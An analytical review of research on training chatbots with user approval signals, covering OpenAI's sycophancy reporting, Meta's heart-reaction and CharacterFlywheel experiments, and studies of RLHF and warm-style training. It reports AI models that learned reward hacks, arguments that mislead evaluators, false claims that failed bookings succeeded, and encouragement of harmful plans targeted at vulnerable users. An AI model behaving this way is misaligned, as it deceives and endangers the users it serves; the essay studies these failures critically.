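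Separate figures for sycophancy are harder to find in the 2026 system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it. The card does report on emotional reliance, which OpenAI tested in simulated conversations with difficult users. In these, 96.1 per cent of messages from the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 98.9 per cent for its predecessor, a difference that OpenAI did not consider significant. But a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has sections on deception, hallucination and mental health, but none specifically on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure it internally, but outsiders cannot use these sections to compare later models with the 2025 figures.

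The August card shows a safer way to use negative feedback. OpenAI tested its new models on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and another model with web access checked the answers. This method uses complaints to help find difficult questions without letting users' approval determine the score. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was about 60 per cent lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant.

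OpenAI also acted on its promise to test whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results from 596 prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82 per cent, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Some of the increase was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The test has, on average, fewer than three prompts for each of the 225 parts of the Spec it covers, and the paper gives no separate figure for sycophancy. A model could therefore become more sycophantic while its overall score rose.

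Users still disagree about how much has changed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever. Its reporter's own tests suggested otherwise, but five tests by one person are too few to settle the question.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. In the new text, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It asks the model to consider how users might respond if they had more information or thought for longer. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must leave the decision to the user.

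Users can still ask for a one-sided answer. Otherwise, the model should approach questions objectively and not try to infer which viewpoint they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Flattery can be difficult to judge because encouragement is sometimes good advice. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

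The update to the Spec also removes most of its detailed style guidance, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. This makes it more important to separate style from substance when collecting feedback. If a user clicks thumbs-up on a warm answer that agrees with them, the click does not show whether they liked the warmth or the agreement.

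## Love reactions and engagement in Meta's chatbots

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded heart emojis from users. This isolated the effect of user ratings, and OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update include no such experiment. With more weight on hearts, users gave more of them, but the answers scored lower for helpfulness and the chatbot wrote "bye" more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation.

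### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week.

When hearts were 10 percentage points more common on a user's first day, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. An 8 per cent increase in odds is modest. If 30 per cent of users normally stayed, it would raise the share to 31.6 per cent.

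These figures adjust for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, but they are still correlations. People who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so getting the same people to give more hearts might not bring any of them back. Even if hearts did cause retention, the effect here would be tiny, because users give a heart to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. Meta's largest increase in that rate, 28 per cent, adds 0.028 percentage points. If the retention figures refer to the share of messages with a heart, that would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02 per cent.

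### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability p that a reply would get a heart. It read up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply. For each example, training minimised

−log p if the reply got a heart, and −log(1 − p) if it did not

The training set had 1 million examples. Only about 1,000 would have been positive at the natural rate of hearts, so the team added more positive examples until they made up 10 per cent of the set.

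Unlike ordinary RLHF reward models, this one was not trained on comparisons between two answers to the same message. In a separate experiment on public data, removing such pairs reduced accuracy by only about 3 per cent, and the gap shrank as the amount of data grew. A more serious weakness is that a missing heart counts as a negative label, so a correct answer gets the same label as nonsense if the user reads it and closes the app without reacting.

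On new conversations, the reward model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85 per cent of the time. Its average score for a chatbot also predicted the change in hearts that A/B tests recorded, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, none of them trained for hearts.

The reward model was trained to predict hearts, but it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though the replies that users loved included factual answers that seemed correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send hearts for them. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

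### Three weights on the same reward

The three versions started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, built from the choices of trained annotators, and 0.3 on the safety reward, and differed only in the weight on hearts. At each step the model wrote four drafts, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit the change. Meta then ran an A/B test with at least 1 million prompts for each version.

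| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

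In a million messages, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues report a 4 per cent loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If Meta added 10 points to every score, the same losses would come out as about 1 and 2 per cent. If each version's gap from the baseline were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52 per cent of the time and to the aggressive version about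 56 per cent of the time. The decline is real, but most users would not notice it in a single conversation.

Length did not cause these changes. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.10), and the average length of replies hardly changed. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, which a developer who monitored only word counts would have missed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

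### Why the chatbot kept writing "bye"

When one user greeted the chatbot, the baseline model returned the greeting and asked how it could help, while a version trained for hearts said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the aggressive version, mostly when the user's message was unclear.

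This habit came from the training data. People often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A satisfying conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model learned that goodbyes and hearts go together, and the generator then produced goodbyes without the satisfying conversation, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

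The goodbyes were the most visible reward hack, but they explain little of the increase in hearts. In a million messages, the aggressive version would write "bye" in about 20,800 more messages than the baseline. If each of those was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone.

Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which Han and colleagues define as questions at the end of a reply. Some are filler, such as "How can I help you further?" But when someone asks whether a medicine is safe, a question about what else they take may be the most useful part of the reply. Han and colleagues did not count how many of the missing questions were useful.

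The other rewards also did little to directly offset the reward for hearts on such messages, because each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts and the helpfulness reward did not score replies to the hearts prompts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye could then earn reward when the user is leaving, but not in answer to a greeting. They have not tested this. Instead, they limited the problem by trying several weights and judging the moderate version to be the best balance.

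*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour instead of a single reaction. If a change to the model raised the predicted number of hearts but lowered the chance that users would keep talking, a developer could notice the conflict and penalise the unwanted behaviour.

Rewarding longer conversations would not be a safe correction, because it could encourage the opposite fault of delaying users who want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, which offer simulated friendship or romance. In 37 per cent of cases, the app used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell. In experiments with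 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to want to stop using the app, so a company that measured only session length would count a damaging reply as a success.

### CharacterFlywheel

Another team at Meta has optimised for engagement over a much longer period. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight afterwards. They compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic for each.

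The tests measured *engagement breadth* and *engagement depth*. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages with the product, averaged over everyone in the test group. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who engaged at least once.

Depth can be misleading on its own. Suppose 50 people each send 10 messages a week and another 50 each send 50, so depth is 30. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 50, although the total number of messages falls from 3,000 to 2,500. Breadth would also fall, so using both measures gives some protection.

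A model cannot learn directly from a weekly average, so the team used reward models as substitutes. The main one learned from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Others predicted user actions such as continuing the conversation, sending a heart or clicking thumbs-up.

Nie and colleagues decided not to use these predictions of user behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They found that thumbs-up clicks tend to come at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, as Han's team found for hearts. Users also tend to give the thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer rather than to its clarifying questions, so the reward model favours wordy replies over questions. The proportion of positive reactions also varies by activity, so a reward model can score well by recognising, for example, romantic role-play, without judging the reply.

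The team still used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up to help select drafts for training. Selecting drafts this way applies less optimisation pressure than using the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Version 12

Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, so 50 per cent means no improvement. They calculated it separately for conversations from ordinary users and for internal conversations from annotators and other testers.

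Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, at 70.7 per cent. But its win rate on internal conversations was only 43.7 per cent, so the reward model usually scored the old version higher on them. In the A/B test, breadth was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
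|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation. Training had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, and the reward model scored such replies unreliably. They now try to keep win rates below 65 per cent, ideally near 60, and treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

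The evidence for the 65 per cent limit is weak. Versions 11 and 14 had the two largest gains in breadth, and both exceeded the limit on user conversations. If Meta had enforced the limit strictly, it would have rejected the version with the largest gain. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but by their own figures version 14 did not.

The gap between the win rates separates the failure from the successes much better. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and 11 for version 14, the next highest. This makes sense because a real improvement should usually show up on both sets of conversations, while a trick may work on only one. But with only one clear failure among eight releases, nobody can say how large a gap is dangerous.

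The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 matched annotators' choices on 63 per cent of the newest live-chat comparisons in its training data, but on only 55 per cent of those in the next batch. Collecting fresh conversations helped. In one A/B test, a model trained on prompts from users of the latest version had 10.6 per cent more depth than one trained on prompts from users of earlier versions.

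Engagement could also rise for reasons unrelated to the text. Version 9 let users ask for pictures. In a separate test, this feature raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, about as much as the whole version did. In version 10 the model began adding pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues consider this the main cause of that version's gain.

### Tracking emojis, length and stock phrases

The team also monitored what they call stylistic artefacts, surface features that training might exaggerate, such as reply length, emoji count, lists, and phrases like "I feel like". They compared how often each feature appeared in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected, and did the same for the drafts the reward model accepted and rejected. To keep the reward models from learning to favour such features, the team removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or emoji count. They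 also checked the model after each training stage to find out which one had introduced a change.

In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to imitation, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. They now also clean the conversations used as prompts.

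At one point, "OMG" appeared in 4.1 per cent of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2 per cent. Removing such stock phrases from the training data and prompts cut their frequency in live conversations by 60 per cent.

The evidence that emojis contributed to version 12's failure is weaker. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in emoji use around versions 11 and 12, but in their figures 16.7 per cent of version 12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2 per cent for version 10 and 27.8 per cent for version 1.

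Average reply length varied between 41 and 68 tokens and was slightly lower at the end than at the start, so padding can't explain the gains in engagement. Length doesn't show whether the replies were accurate or complete.

### What the benchmark scores can show

Nie and colleagues tested general ability on public benchmarks. They compared version 7, the last before the launch, with Llama 3.1 70B, the model they started from. The next table also includes an early version and a late one.

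| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 72.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 26.5% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 68.0% | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5% | 63.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
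| MBPP (programming) | 86.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5% | 59.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

Version 7 did worse on every test, by 17.5 points on MATH and 19.4 on MBPP. This comparison cannot show that training for engagement made the model less capable.

The Llama scores match those in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for Meta's own fine-tuned version, which had already been trained extensively in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The gap therefore reflects every difference between the two training programmes. CharacterFlywheel's training data covered safety, playing characters and generating images, as well as engaging conversation.

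The test conditions also differ. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 83.6 per cent on MMLU when the model was given five example questions, while Nie and colleagues label their comparison as having none. It reports 86.0 per cent on an extended edition of MBPP without examples, while they label their MBPP test as having three. This difference may explain part of the largest gap.

The later versions are also evidence against a simple trade-off between engagement and benchmark scores. Meta continued to train for engagement after the launch, yet by version 14 most scores had risen, and the MMLU score was above Llama's. Only the two programming tests fell, HumanEval by about 1 point and MBPP by a further 11. To measure how engagement training affects these scores, Meta would have to train the same model with and without the engagement reward, changing nothing else, as Han and colleagues did with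 hearts. Even then, a model can do well on these benchmarks, which consist of exam questions and programming tasks, and still tell a user something false in conversation.

### Engagement as a proxy for users' welfare

Nie and colleagues argue, with some good evidence, that optimising for engagement works if developers monitor many measures at once and correct problems in the next version. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, according to an LLM judge. Needless refusals to users fell from 48.8 per cent in version 9 to 20.4 per cent in version 15. Six of the eight public releases improved on both engagement measures (they count seven), and two of the strongest versions followed the one clear failure.

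Nie and colleagues treat engagement as the goal. They describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but their tests measured how often and how much people used it. Engagement is probably a better proxy here than for a medical chatbot, since people partly want an enjoyable conversation from a fictional character, but they can also spend time on things that do them no good.

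The best evidence on this comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to variants of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some variants cool and formal, and others warm and eager to form a relationship, with humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience.

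On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the warm variants 7.4 points more engaging than the cool ones, but no more helpful. People with a warm variant were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet after a month the groups did not differ detectably in emotional health, such as depression and anxiety, or in social health, such as loneliness.

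The advantage in engagement also shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. If users of Meta's characters react similarly, a seven-day test would exaggerate the lasting appeal of a warmer model.

The experiment is limited evidence about Meta. Kirk and colleagues fixed how often people talked to the model, so their "engagement" is a rating rather than a measure of use. They also found no general harm from the warm variants, only a lack of benefit. After a month, participants who discussed emotional subjects did have slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But comparison with people who used the model only once suggests that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed.

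Observational research tends to suggest harm, but it is weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companion chatbots more intensively tended to keep doing so, and that this sustained use was associated with lower well-being later. The associations were very small, and people whose lives were getting worse may simply have turned to chatbots more.

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, points out that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and cannot easily turn them into a training signal. They are hard to train on because a change in someone's loneliness after a month does not show which of several hundred replies contributed to it. Measuring them is easier, since a company that already gives a tenth of its users a new model for a week could leave some of them on it for longer, then ask them and users of the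 old model the questions about mood and loneliness that Kirk and colleagues used. The answers would be too slow and too sparse to train on, but the company could still use them to decide whether to keep the new model.

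## Experiments on training for approval

Users may approve of generated text because it is correct or only because it seems correct, and a company that records only their reactions cannot tell which it has trained for. In its experiment with heart reactions, for example, Meta reported helpfulness and safety but not factual accuracy. Researchers can tell the difference by setting tasks with known answers. When one team did this, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing but hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks.

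### Wrong answers that convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters. The team had the right answers to the reading questions and an average of 34 tests for each program.

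For reading, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. No large set of human judgements existed for programming, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes. They earned more money for correct judgements.

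| | Reading, judgement-based reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to wrong programs. With the judgement-based reward, the evaluators did worse than chance on the reading task.

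Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one's was more convincing and included plausible statistics. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

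As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. Carelessness among the students does not explain the problem either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained for approval.

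The time limit probably matters a great deal. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely largely on the model's argument. They would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers if they had read the whole passage. But ordinary users who rate chatbots often spend even less time and seldom have the source in front of them.

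The problem was also hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on programs written by the model trained with RLHF.

### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Wen's evaluators were trying to find the right answer, but a chatbot's users may want something else, such as encouragement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used a training method that needs only single rated conversations, because real thumbs data seldom contains two answers to the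 same message.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating, and the model learned to give the bad answers within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed and users could not see the failure, it told them the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks, and in political conversations it agreed with even the most extreme views.

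The experiment shows that earlier safety training did not stop the model from learning such behaviour, but not how often real people would reward it, because the researchers had written the simulated users to do so. More surprisingly, when they had only 2 per cent of users in conversations resembling therapy reward encouragement of harmful plans, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted them when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

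Averages would hide this behaviour. If the model gave dangerous advice to 20 people in 1,000 conversations and good advice to the other 980, its thumbs-up rate would be slightly higher than before. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model scored no differently from the untrained one. A larger test of the same kind would help only if some of its prompts came from people like those 20.

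The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on public tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

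The behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The main experiments used conversations of one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not significantly increase harm, but this may be due more to the training method than to longer conversations being safer.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Companies and campaigns may also train a model to win customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each text had a factual source: a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions, and the models trained on the version that the majority preferred. In a second variant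 of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o then compared the texts with their sources. The next table gives the share of texts with each problem before and after training with comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
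| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou's best-known figure, a 189 per cent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29 per cent.

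Some of the other changes are small enough to be chance. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, it misrepresented about 9 products before training and 13 afterwards. The link with commercial success is also weaker than the title suggests. When Qwen was trained on choices alone, its misrepresentation rose by more than half but its sales hardly changed. The abstract pairs 6.3 per cent more sales with 14 per cent more deception, but the two figures come from different training variants of Llama.

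In 925 comparisons of product descriptions by Llama, real people preferred the trained model's version 56 per cent of the time. El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly chosen messages, so it is unclear how much of the increase in problems came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

### Warm and cold training

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did include a control of this sort. They trained models directly to sound warm, without using approval as a signal. Users' heart reactions had also encouraged warmth in Meta's chatbot.

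Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in general knowledge. The overall increase was 7.4 points, from starting error rates of 4 to 35 per cent. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages, and presumably describes particular models or conditions.

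The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals varied with what else the user wrote alongside the question. It grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Retraining alone therefore does not explain the warm models' errors. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, though, since a rewriter aiming for directness may also remove hedges and reassurances that make it easier to avoid contradicting someone.

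Length explains very little of the effect. The warm answers were 143 characters shorter on average, and shorter answers were slightly less accurate in these tests, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A general loss of capability doesn't explain it either, because all the models except the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the decline. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

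Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. A model trained to sound like a kind friend may also pick up a friend's reluctance to contradict. They have not tested this explanation, or whether examples of kind disagreement would prevent the errors.

### How people rate agreement

Training for approval encourages sycophancy only if people approve of sycophantic responses. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that took their side.

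These people were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. In the preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these participants also rated the answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

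Nobody knows who was at fault in those conflicts, so the greater confidence could sometimes have been justified. To address this, the other two experiments used written dilemmas in which most people on an internet forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the narrator, and the effects on their judgement were larger. These judgements did not differ significantly according to whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, or whether participants believed a person had written it.

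Later experiments agree only in part. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

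In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini different system prompts and randomly assigned 200 people to discuss politics with one version, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. The "objective" version put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary model and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model.

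A likely reason is that the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. On one set of questions it sided with the user 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the objective version and 90 per cent for the most sycophantic. Approval may rise with agreement up to a point and then level off. If so, a developer who trains for ratings would have little reason to make such a model more flattering, and some reason not to make it more candid. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also found that the less accurate versions had no significant effect on the quality of the finished emails or on how often people changed their political opinions.

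Tone can influence people even when the content stays the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The chatbot was either warm or neutral, and participants could look up the facts. People with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Whether participants checked at all depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found no such effect of tone, possibly because their participants were judging a quarrel, about which people have their own opinions, whereas few people know facts such as which country has the most forest per person.

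### What caused the errors

Wen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training for approval itself makes a model misleading, because they changed the reward but kept the task the same. Cheng and colleagues show that agreement raises ratings, and Ibrahim and colleagues show that warmth raises error rates. These findings make OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident more plausible, but they come from different models, people and tasks. One of Wen's reward models had learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, but none of the studies trained a chatbot on ratings from its own real users and then checked whether its answers were true.

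The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. Some of Williams's users rewarded harm because the researchers had designed them to, and El and Zou's customers could not return a disappointing product. The short experiments also leave out what happens when real users later find out that they have been misled, as they sometimes do, and the slower effects of agreement, such as a user gradually ceasing to ask anyone else.

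Most of the models trained for approval had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. A more capable model can more often win approval by getting the answer right, but it may also be better at hiding when it does not know the answer. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

### A support agent rewarded for supported claims

A developer can avoid much of this by rewarding an answer's content instead of the reaction to it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech did this for an agent that answers customers' questions about its referral programme, which pays people for inviting friends.

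T-Tech had thousands of replies by human operators, but imitating them was risky. Operators could see records that the agent could not, so an agent that copied their style would learn to state facts it could not check. A program split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and found that the agent's sources fully supported only 75 per cent of the claims. The team used the unsupported claims to find gaps in those sources and the supported ones to define what a good answer should contain.

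The resulting *claim-level reward* scores an answer by its individual claims. Its core is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

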